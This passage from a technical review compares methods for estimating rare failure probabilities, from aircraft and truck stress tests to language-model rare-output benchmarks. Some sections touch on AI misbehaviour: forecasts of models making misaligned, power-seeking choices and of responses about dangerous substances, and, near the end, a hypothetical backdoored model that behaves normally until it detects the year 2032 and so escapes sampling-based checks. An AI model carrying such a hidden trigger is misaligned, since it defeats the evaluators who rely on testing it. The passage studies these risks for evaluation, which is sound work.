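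On the F-16, the low-rank proposals scored 0.52 and 0.60, and the full ones scored 0.65 and 0.89. The proposal with the highest score gave an estimate that was 99.8% too low. Plots of the flights showed that the estimates were poor because the full proposals had undergone mode collapse, meaning they had concentrated on one way of failing. They produced only stalls, while the low-rank proposals produced both stalls and crashes.

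The large number of inputs probably makes the score misleading. Suppose a system with 200 standard Gaussian inputs has two failure modes, each 3.5 from the origin, in opposite directions. Two failures from the same mode are typically about 20 apart and two from opposite modes about 21 apart, but individual distances vary by about 1, so a draw from the wrong mode can easily fall inside the neighbourhood. Kruse and colleagues calculated the score from the sensor errors. They propose also calculating it from the resulting trajectories, which differ greatly between a stall and a crash.

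Their other score sorts the failures into bins and counts the bins in which the proposal's share differs significantly from the true share. On the F-16, at least 93% of the bins differed for each of the four proposals, a clear warning. On Branches with 40 inputs, 13% differed for the best proposal and 94% for the worst. But both scores need a supply of true failures, and anyone who has one can usually estimate the failure probability from the Monte Carlo run that produced it.

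### Estimators that learn to cause failures

Another way to find failures is adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning. A program controls disturbances, such as gusts or sensor errors, and earns a reward for causing a failure with likely disturbances. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, note that this usually produces many variations of the same failure. The program can report the probability density of each one, but readers can easily mistake a tiny density for a tiny risk because the density doesn't measure how many similar failures are nearby.

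Their remedy is to use what the program has learned as an importance sampling proposal. At each step, the simulation takes a disturbance from the original distribution and, 95% of the time, adds the push that the program recommends for the current state. The test problem is an aircraft that drifts sideways as it approaches a runway. It starts off the centre line by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation 0.1, and ten gusts with standard deviation 0.03 then move it. It fails if it lands more than 1 from the centre line on either side. The final position is a sum of Gaussians, so this is the two-sided threshold again:

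$$p=2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.1^2+10\times0.03^2}}\right)=2\,\Phi(-7.25)=4.02\times10^{-13}$$

After 25,000 training episodes and ten million sampling episodes, the estimate was $3.25\times10^{-13}$ with a standard error of $1.38\times10^{-13}$. The true value is within one standard error of this estimate, but so is $2.01\times10^{-13}$, the value an estimator would converge to if it had found only one side. The estimate therefore doesn't establish that both failure modes were included, although a plot of the learned flights shows aircraft leaving on both sides.

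The formula also shows a weakness in the method. About half of the failure probability comes from flights that start more than 0.53 off the centre line, which is over five standard deviations. The program shifts the gusts but not the starting positions, so ten million episodes include only about one such start, and a single one can dominate the estimate. Shifting the starting positions too would help a great deal, because an even mixture of two ideally shifted Gaussians would have an error of at most 0.1% with the same number of draws. Lipkis and Agogino warn that a partly trained program consistently leads to underestimates and that the estimates get worse over long sequences.

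They replaced importance sampling in a 2025 workshop paper. Lipkis and Agogino, in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, start Markov chains from the failures that the program has found and estimate the logarithm of the failure probability directly. Let $D(x)$ be the closest that a simulated flight comes to failure, with zero meaning failure. For each $\theta$ between 0 and 1, they define an intermediate distribution proportional to

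$$f(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{b\,D(x)}{\ln\theta}\right)$$

where $b$ is a positive constant. Since $\ln\theta$ is negative, the exponential penalises flights that stay far from failure. Near $\theta=0$ the penalty vanishes and the distribution is the original one. Near $\theta=1$ it is so severe that only failures remain. Adding up the small changes between the two ends gives

$$\ln p=-\int_0^1\frac{b\;E_\theta[D(X)]}{\theta\,(\ln\theta)^2}\,d\theta$$

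where $E_\theta$ is the average under the intermediate distribution, which the Markov chains supply.

The problem with a known answer involves a drone whose height changes at random in five steps, each with a standard deviation of one metre. The drone fails if it drops by more than 15 metres, which has a probability of $\Phi(-15/\sqrt5)=9.85\times10^{-12}$. This formula covers only the final height, but including flights that drop too far and then recover would add at most 0.3%. Ten million simulated flights gave a log-probability of −25.48 with a standard error of 0.58, compared with the exact value of −25.34. The estimated probability was therefore 13% too low, and its standard error corresponds to a factor of 1.8 in either direction.

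A thousand repetitions revealed a bias, even though this single result looks excellent. On average, the log estimate was about 0.7 standard errors too high. With an error bar of 0.58, that is an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. A nominal 95% interval would contain the true value only about 89% of the time. Because all the runs share the bias, it could not have been detected without the exact answer. Lipkis and Agogino suspect that the bias equals $\ln 2$ standard errors in general and suggest that a correction might be possible, but one drone moving in a single dimension is weak evidence for a general correction.

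Their second problem is closer to a real software fault. A drone has to hover inside a square, and its controller corrects whichever coordinate is further off. A sign error in the code leaves four narrow diagonal corridors where it makes no correction. The program learned to push the drone out along these corridors, while ten million ordinary flights contained no failures. The failure probability is therefore below about $3\times10^{-7}$ with 95% confidence, but there is no reference value for checking estimates. Because the drone's state is only two coordinates, a numerical recursion like the one for the queues could have supplied a reference value.

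The same is true of many teaching examples. *Algorithms for Validation*, an MIT Press textbook by Mykel Kochenderfer and three co-authors, covers falsification and failure probability estimation, according to Penguin Random House. A JuliaCon talk (2025) applied some of the book's algorithms to two aircraft on a collision course, where a run of observation errors can mislead the controller meant to keep them apart. If the errors are independent over time and the controller acts only on the latest observation, a recursion over the aircraft's relative positions and speeds gives the collision probability to any practical precision.

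### What a reference value costs

For traffic, simulation has to replace the recursion. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) studied an automated car at a four-way intersection that misreads another car's position and speed. Its readings have four errors at each of 23 moments, or 92 in all. The researchers ran about 770 million crude Monte Carlo simulations over three weeks on a computer cluster. In 707 million of these, the other car came from the same road, and 1,028 of those runs ended in a collision. This gives a failure probability of $1.45\times10^{-6}$ for that scenario, with an error of about 3%.

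Wang and colleagues used the collisions to test a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into samples resembling its training data. In the rarest scenario, 21% of the model's samples caused a collision, while the cross-entropy method with a single Gaussian found none. In another scenario, the cross-entropy method produced collisions more often (1.3% against the diffusion model's 0.5%), but its coverage score, calculated from the cars' trajectories, was only 0.48, against 0.90 for the diffusion model. They did not use either method to estimate the failure probability, although their reference values would have allowed a thorough check.

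### From small problems to a commercial truck

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies two of these search methods to a commercial planner from Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck developer. Researchers had previously tried them mostly on simple academic driving models. One such model collided in 40% of ordinary simulations, whereas the commercial planner had no collisions in 2,000.

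In the test scenario, a car cuts in front of the truck, and random errors distort the truck's estimate of the car's position. Adaptive stress testing learns which errors cause a collision. The other method, diffusion-based failure sampling, generates sequences of errors with a diffusion model, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, and retrains the model on them.

| Method | Simulations | Collisions | Average log-density of the errors |
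|---|---|---|---|
| Crude Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Adaptive stress testing is far better at the first task. Diffusion-based sampling is better at the second, because the collisions it finds require much more plausible errors. Neither method's collision rate estimates how often the truck fails. Changing only the learning rate, a training setting, moved the collision rate of adaptive stress testing from 96% to 3% with the same truck.

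Warner and colleagues also report that adaptive stress testing is prone to mode collapse, meaning that the failures it finds all follow a similar pattern. They compared 300 of these failures using principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in data. The sideways errors were nearly alike in all of them, and the errors along the road formed three groups. The program had also learned to push the perceived position to the right before the collision, though only a push to the left was necessary. Warner and colleagues propose changing the reward to discourage the unnecessary push, and suggest rescaling the error model during training to counter mode collapse. In falsification, mode collapse means finding few faults to repair, but it would also make an importance sampling estimate too low, as with the full proposals on the F-16.

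The search still found five planner failures among the nine collisions from diffusion-based sampling. In the other four, the truck could not have braked in time. But the study doesn't estimate a failure probability, and from the 2,000 clean runs we can conclude only that it is below about 0.15%, with 95% confidence. Each run took about 47 seconds, so if the true probability were one in a million, computing a reference value with a 10% error would take around 150 years on one such machine.

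### What the small problems leave out

The most obvious difference is the truck's long input sequence. The landing aircraft has 11 random inputs and the falling drone has five, and in both only their sum matters. Branches has up to 60, but only two combinations of them matter. The truck has two position errors ten times a second, or 1,200 inputs in a minute, and their order matters too, because a push to the left has little effect unless it comes at the right moment. With that many inputs, a Gaussian proposal that is only slightly too wide in each input can become useless, as on the linear threshold.

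Outcomes in real systems can also change abruptly. A planner that chooses between separate paths may brake after one sensor reading and continue after another that is almost identical. The synthetic problems mostly have smooth boundaries, so tests near one part of a boundary help locate the rest. When outcomes jump, neighbouring tests may not indicate that a failure is nearby, as in the system with the altered strip. Of the problems here, the hovering drone with faulty corridors models this best, and a version with a reference value would be a valuable test problem.

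The third difference is that a test problem comes with an exact input distribution, while the distribution for a real vehicle is a guess or a convention. Errors in that distribution can easily affect the result more than the estimator's own errors. If the falling drone's gusts had a standard deviation of 1.1 metres instead of 1, its failure probability would be 54 times as large. Warner and colleagues avoid measuring real sensors by treating the error model as the worst case a specification allows. They reason that a sensor with smaller errors should be at least as safe.

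That argument covers the size of each error but not how errors persist over time. Warner and colleagues treat the errors at successive moments as independent. In the drone problem, giving every pair of gusts a correlation of 0.2 leaves each gust the same size but raises the failure probability by a factor of about 29,000, from $9.85\times10^{-12}$ to $2.9\times10^{-7}$. Lipkis and Agogino likewise warn that neglecting a small correlation between steps can hide a failure mode completely.

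Failures found in a simulator may not occur on the real system, and scenarios that look safe in the simulator may fail in reality, as Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) stress in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*. Their method uses a limited number of tests on the target system to correct the simulator's predictions. On tasks that included a real four-legged robot, it found up to twice as many failures as the methods they compared it with. It looks for many different failures but doesn't estimate their total probability.

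## Language models: checking estimates where no formula exists

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The program then either takes the highest-scoring token or draws one at random, favouring high scores. In principle, the recursion that solved the queues could calculate the chance of a rare output exactly. It needed only 209 equations for two queues with room for 20, because a queue's future depends only on how many customers are waiting. But a language model's next token depends on all the text so far, so the recursion would need a separate equation for every possible text. GPT-2 Small, an early model from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about $10^{47}$ different texts of ten tokens.

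Where no formula gives the true probability, researchers run the model billions of times and count how often the output occurs. They choose models small enough to run that many times, and outputs that are rare but still common enough to turn up.

### A benchmark built by brute force

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced the benchmark that later work builds on. It uses three transformer language models, with one, two and four layers. Each model always outputs the token with the highest logit, so only the prompt is random. Eight recipes generate prompts by drawing each token independently, for example from hexadecimal characters, English words or Python code. The rare event is that the model outputs a particular target token. In the notation used so far, $g$ is the highest logit of any other token minus the target's logit.

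Wu and Hilton ran each model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) prompts from each recipe. Each run gives a reference value for every token in the vocabulary. They selected up to 256 targets for each model and recipe from the tokens with measured probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimator could use roughly $2^{16}$ (about 65,000) model calls per recipe or target, too few for crude Monte Carlo to sample most of these tokens even once.

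The reference values for the rarest events are imprecise. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimate a relative standard error of 4.8% for a probability of $10^{-7}$, 15% for $10^{-8}$ and 48% for $10^{-9}$, where only about four hits are expected. Almost a quarter of the targets for the one-layer model had fewer than 20 hits.

The selection also introduces a bias, because a token had to appear at least five times to qualify. A token with a true probability of $5\times10^{-10}$ has a 7% chance of qualifying, and if it does, its reference value is more than twice its true probability. The smallest reference values will therefore tend to be too high, and a perfect estimator's results would look slightly too low.

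### Four estimators and mixed prompts

Two of Wu and Hilton's estimators apply importance sampling to the prompts. Independent token gradient importance sampling gives each position $i$ in the prompt its own proposal,

$$q_i(x)\propto p_i(x)\,e^{s_i(x)/T}$$

where $p_i$ is the original distribution, $s_i(x)$ is the estimated average effect on the target's logit of putting token $x$ there, and $T$ controls how strong the push is.

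This proposal samples each position independently, so it works poorly when there are several kinds of failing prompt. Suppose the target appears only after ten repetitions of one word or ten of another. A proposal that favours the first word misses the second kind of prompt. One that gives each word half the probability at every position covers both kinds, but only one in 512 of its draws is a failing prompt.

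Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling uses the logit $M_t(x)$ that the target receives after the whole prompt, with $q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{M_t(x)/T}$. This proposal can favour both kinds without favouring mixtures of the two words. To sample from it, however, a Markov chain changes one token at a time, so it has to pass through those unlikely mixtures to get from one kind to the other. It can get stuck, just as subset simulation does. (The last line of the printed pseudocode has the importance weight upside down, though the formula in the text is correct.)

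Wu and Hilton's other two estimators can work without finding a failing prompt. They run the model on ordinary prompts, record its activations (the internal numbers from which it computes the logits) or its logits, and extrapolate from them. The simpler one fits a Gaussian to the gap $g$. The other, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each recorded activation vector into a part $a$ along one chosen direction and a remainder $b$, then combines every $a$ with every $b$, which turns $2^{16}$ real vectors into $2^{32}$ artificial ones.

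The method assumes that $a$ and $b$ are independent, but its construction only makes them uncorrelated. A mixture of prompts shows the difference. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are single numbers and the target appears when $a+b\ge5\sqrt2$. Half of the prompts are code, for which $a$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2, and $b$ is zero. The other half are prose, for which the roles are reversed. The two parts are uncorrelated, and the true probability is $\Phi(-5)=2.87\times10^{-7}$. But a quarter of the artificial vectors combine an $a$ from code with a $b$ from prose, which no real prompt does, and the estimate converges to

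$$\tfrac14\,\Phi(-5/\sqrt2)+\tfrac12\,\Phi(-5)=5.1\times10^{-5}$$

This is 178 times too high. In a mixture where large values of $a$ and $b$ occur together unusually often, the estimate would be too low instead.

More samples cannot correct this kind of error. Wu and Hilton found that the decomposition improved with a larger budget but levelled off at a worse score than importance sampling, which they attribute to the independence assumption. Parulekar and Liu found that it overestimates probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

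### Scores that depend on a correction

Wu and Hilton score an estimate $\hat p$ of a probability $p$ with the Itakura–Saito loss,

$$D=\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1$$

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. Many of the estimates were zero, which gives an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton replaced every estimate $\hat p$ with $\alpha\hat p^{\,c}+\beta$ before scoring it. They fitted the three constants to the reference values of the other tokens.

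They also report squared errors on a logarithmic scale, after a similar correction. The table converts these into log errors.

| Estimator | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 1.11 | 1.14 | 1.15 |
| Gaussian fit to $g$ | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.09 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Independent token gradient | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
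| Metropolis–Hastings | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The best estimators are typically wrong by a factor of four to six, compared with about 13 or 14 for a constant guess. The independent proposal does worse on larger models. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens, which the proposal cannot represent.

The correction makes these scores too generous. If an estimator found exactly half of the failing prompts for every token, setting $\alpha=2$ would give it a perfect score, even though reference values are meant to reveal such errors. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody assessing a real model has the reference values needed to fit the constants. They designed a loss that stays finite at zero and used it to score the raw estimates. When they set it to penalize underestimates heavily, as Wu and Hilton's loss does, quadratic logit decomposition beat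 both importance sampling methods on all three models. The ranking reversed because importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

Parulekar and Liu also adapted multilevel splitting to activations. Their method had less bias than quadratic logit decomposition, but it needs a distribution for activations more extreme than any recorded. They use a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian, especially when it has few degrees of freedom. For 12 targets with hexadecimal prompts, the share of estimates at least a thousand times too low was 0% with three degrees of freedom, 8% with five, 50% with ten and 92% with a Gaussian. Repeating the runs would not reveal such errors. In a separate test with five runs per token, estimates for the same token typically varied by at most 0.1 on the base-10 log scale, while errors varied between tokens by 0.7 to 3.1.

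### Extrapolating from the observed tail

A developer may test a thousand queries before releasing a model that will receive billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict what the larger number will bring. Each query has an elicitation probability $p$, the chance that a randomly sampled response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert it into a score $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$ and assume that, among the highest scores, the share of queries above $\psi$ follows a straight line on a log scale:

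$$\ln P(\text{score}>\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test set. Setting the share to $1/n$ then gives a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among $n$ queries:

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a},\qquad p_n=\exp\!\left(-e^{-\psi_n}\right)$$

(The paper's formula for $\psi_n$ has the wrong sign on $b$.) Extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in big samples, predicts such a line for many distributions, but only far enough into the tail. Using the top ten of a thousand queries assumes that they are far enough out.

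To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous substances. They mostly measured the probability of one specified answer, which takes a single pass through the model instead of repeated sampling. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, or up to 500,000 queries when forecasting the chance of at least one bad response. The table gives the average absolute error in orders of magnitude and compares the method with a log-normal curve fitted to all the test queries.

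| Forecast | Straight-line tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one bad response | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The straight-line method is clearly better than the log-normal method, but its error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The straight-line method underestimated in 34% of cases and the log-normal method in 72%.

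The extrapolation can fail when a rare kind of query behaves differently from the rest, as an invented example shows. Suppose the top 1% of ordinary queries have an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-8}$, and the top 0.1% at least $10^{-6}$. Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by 0.75 on the straight line, so the forecast for 100,000 queries is $10^{-3.375}$, or about 0.0004. Now suppose one query in 20,000 is of another kind, perhaps in an unusual language, with an elicitation probability of 0.5. A test set of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing none of them, but 100,000 queries will almost certainly include some, making the forecast more than a thousand times too low. By comparison, uncertainty in the slope from fitting only ten points would change the forecast by a factor of about four in either direction.

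The method can also overestimate. Because the line never levels off, the method always predicts that a large enough deployment will include a query with an elicitation probability close to 1. If a filter kept every query's elicitation probability below 0.01, the forecast would still rise past that limit.

The checks on dangerous substances are a mild test of this weakness, because all the queries for a substance came from the same instruction to the same model. Another experiment used 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions that developers give a model) covering 21 fields of work in 15 tones of voice. Its forecasts of how many prompts lead to misaligned choices, such as seeking power, had an error of 1.05 orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues didn't study changes in the kind of query between testing and deployment. Their largest reference sets, of up to 500,000 queries, reuse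 the same 100,000 queries, so they can't contain any kind of query missing from those 100,000.

### Where counting stops being affordable

A brute-force reference counts failures from every kind of prompt in the correct proportions. But getting a 10% error takes about $100/p$ runs, so Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion prompts are enough only when $p$ is at least $2.3\times10^{-8}$. At $p=10^{-10}$, that many prompts would probably produce no failures. The computation per run grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights in the model, so for a model a thousand times larger, the same total computation would give a 10% error only down to about $p=2\times10^{-5}$.

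Identifying the causes of failures takes more examples than estimating the total failure probability. If one kind of prompt accounts for a quarter of all failures, a sample of four failing prompts will miss it 32% of the time. The rarest cases in Wu and Hilton's benchmark therefore have enough failures to detect an estimate that is ten times too low, but too few to measure mode coverage, the share of failure types that an estimator finds.

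Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, avoid this limit for one type of event. They keep the prompt fixed, let the model sample its continuation at random, and ask how often a chosen token $v$ appears among the next $L$ tokens. Instead of waiting for it to appear, they read off the probability that the model gives it at each step:

$$\hat p=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\mathbf 1\{v\text{ has not yet appeared}\}\;P(v\mid\text{text before step }\ell)$$

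Averaged over all possible continuations, each term is the probability that $v$ first appears at step $\ell$, so the sum is unbiased. Every continuation contributes to the estimate, even if it never contains $v$. For the rarest events, near $10^{-9}$, the standard error was 0.74% on GPT-2 Small and 1.32% on Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion weights. Counting the continuations that contain $v$ would take $10^{11}$ continuations to reach a standard error of 10%.

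They used these references to test an estimator that retrains a copy of the model to produce the target more often, then uses the copy as an importance sampling proposal. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original. For GPT-2 events with probabilities from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-7}$, estimates from 128 draws after training were within a factor of about 15 of the reference values in 95% of runs. For events between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, the method, including training, took less than 1/800 of the computation that crude Monte Carlo would need for the same accuracy.

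Events that could occur in several ways were harder to estimate. In one test, the words "the", "was" and "connect" had to appear within ten tokens. When they had to appear in that order, the probability was $1.25\times10^{-6}$, and the estimator needed 1,152 draws to be within a factor of ten of the reference value in 95% of runs. When any order counted, the probability was $3.72\times10^{-6}$, and the estimator needed 4,096 draws. The specified order accounts for about a third of the second probability, so a proposal that had learned only that order would typically give an estimate about three times too low. This estimate would still pass the factor-of-ten test, but the reference value is precise enough to reveal the error.

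The reference formula works because the model outputs the probability of each token. No such probability is available when the event is an agent deleting important data, and Yang and colleagues say that realistic failures with reliable reference values are still lacking.

### Estimates without sampling

The Alignment Research Center has since turned to networks simple enough to analyze mathematically. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, networks that alternate weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function. The weights are random, the inputs are standard Gaussians, and the task is to estimate the average output of one particular network without running it.

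A network with no hidden layer outputs a weighted sum of Gaussians, so this is the linear threshold again and the tail is known. With one hidden layer, the average output can still be computed exactly. If each hidden unit outputs $\max(0,z)$ and its input $z$ has standard deviation $\sigma$, its average output is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$. The inputs to later layers are no longer Gaussian, so the method approximates their distribution by carrying the means, the covariances and then higher-order cumulants from layer to layer. These higher-order cumulants measure departure from a Gaussian.

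Wu and colleagues prove that, for wide networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, the method reaches a given small error faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 units, it was sometimes over 100 times more efficient. They also found that its advantage increases as the event becomes rarer.

The footbridge shows why rare events need more than the mean and variance. Its performance function is itself a small network with one hidden unit:

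$$g=4-u_1-\max(0,\ u_2-u_1-0.5)$$

The exact mean of $g$ is 3.65 and its standard deviation is 0.839. A Gaussian with those values gives a failure probability of $6.7\times10^{-6}$, while the true value is $3.51\times10^{-5}$. The Gaussian estimate is about five times too low because taking the smaller of two margins makes low values of $g$ more common than under a Gaussian.

A network with random weights is also easier to analyse than a trained one, because training can build in specific rules. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* calls random networks part of the "base case" for working up to trained ones. The center's research plan, set out in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, still needs ways to find the structure that training adds and to handle real-world inputs instead of random ones.

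Wu and Hilton give an example where sampling-free estimation should outperform sampling. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can find an input that leads to a chosen output, but treating the outputs as random gives the correct probability. That assumption can fail if a model has a hidden trigger. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that might behave normally until it detects that the year is 2032. An estimator that treated this model's behaviour as random would miss the trigger unless it recognised the rule in the weights. Brute-force sampling would also miss it if the prompts never mentioned that year.

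A small network with a known failure probability can test for this. Suppose the footbridge, like the altered system, also fails when $u_2\le-3.5$, through a third margin of $1000(u_2+3.5)$. The network needs only a few more hidden units to compute the smallest of the three margins. Its output is unchanged above $u_2=-3.49$, but the failure probability rises to $2.68\times10^{-4}$. An estimator that reads the weights has direct access to the new margin, while one that only runs the network has just the outputs.
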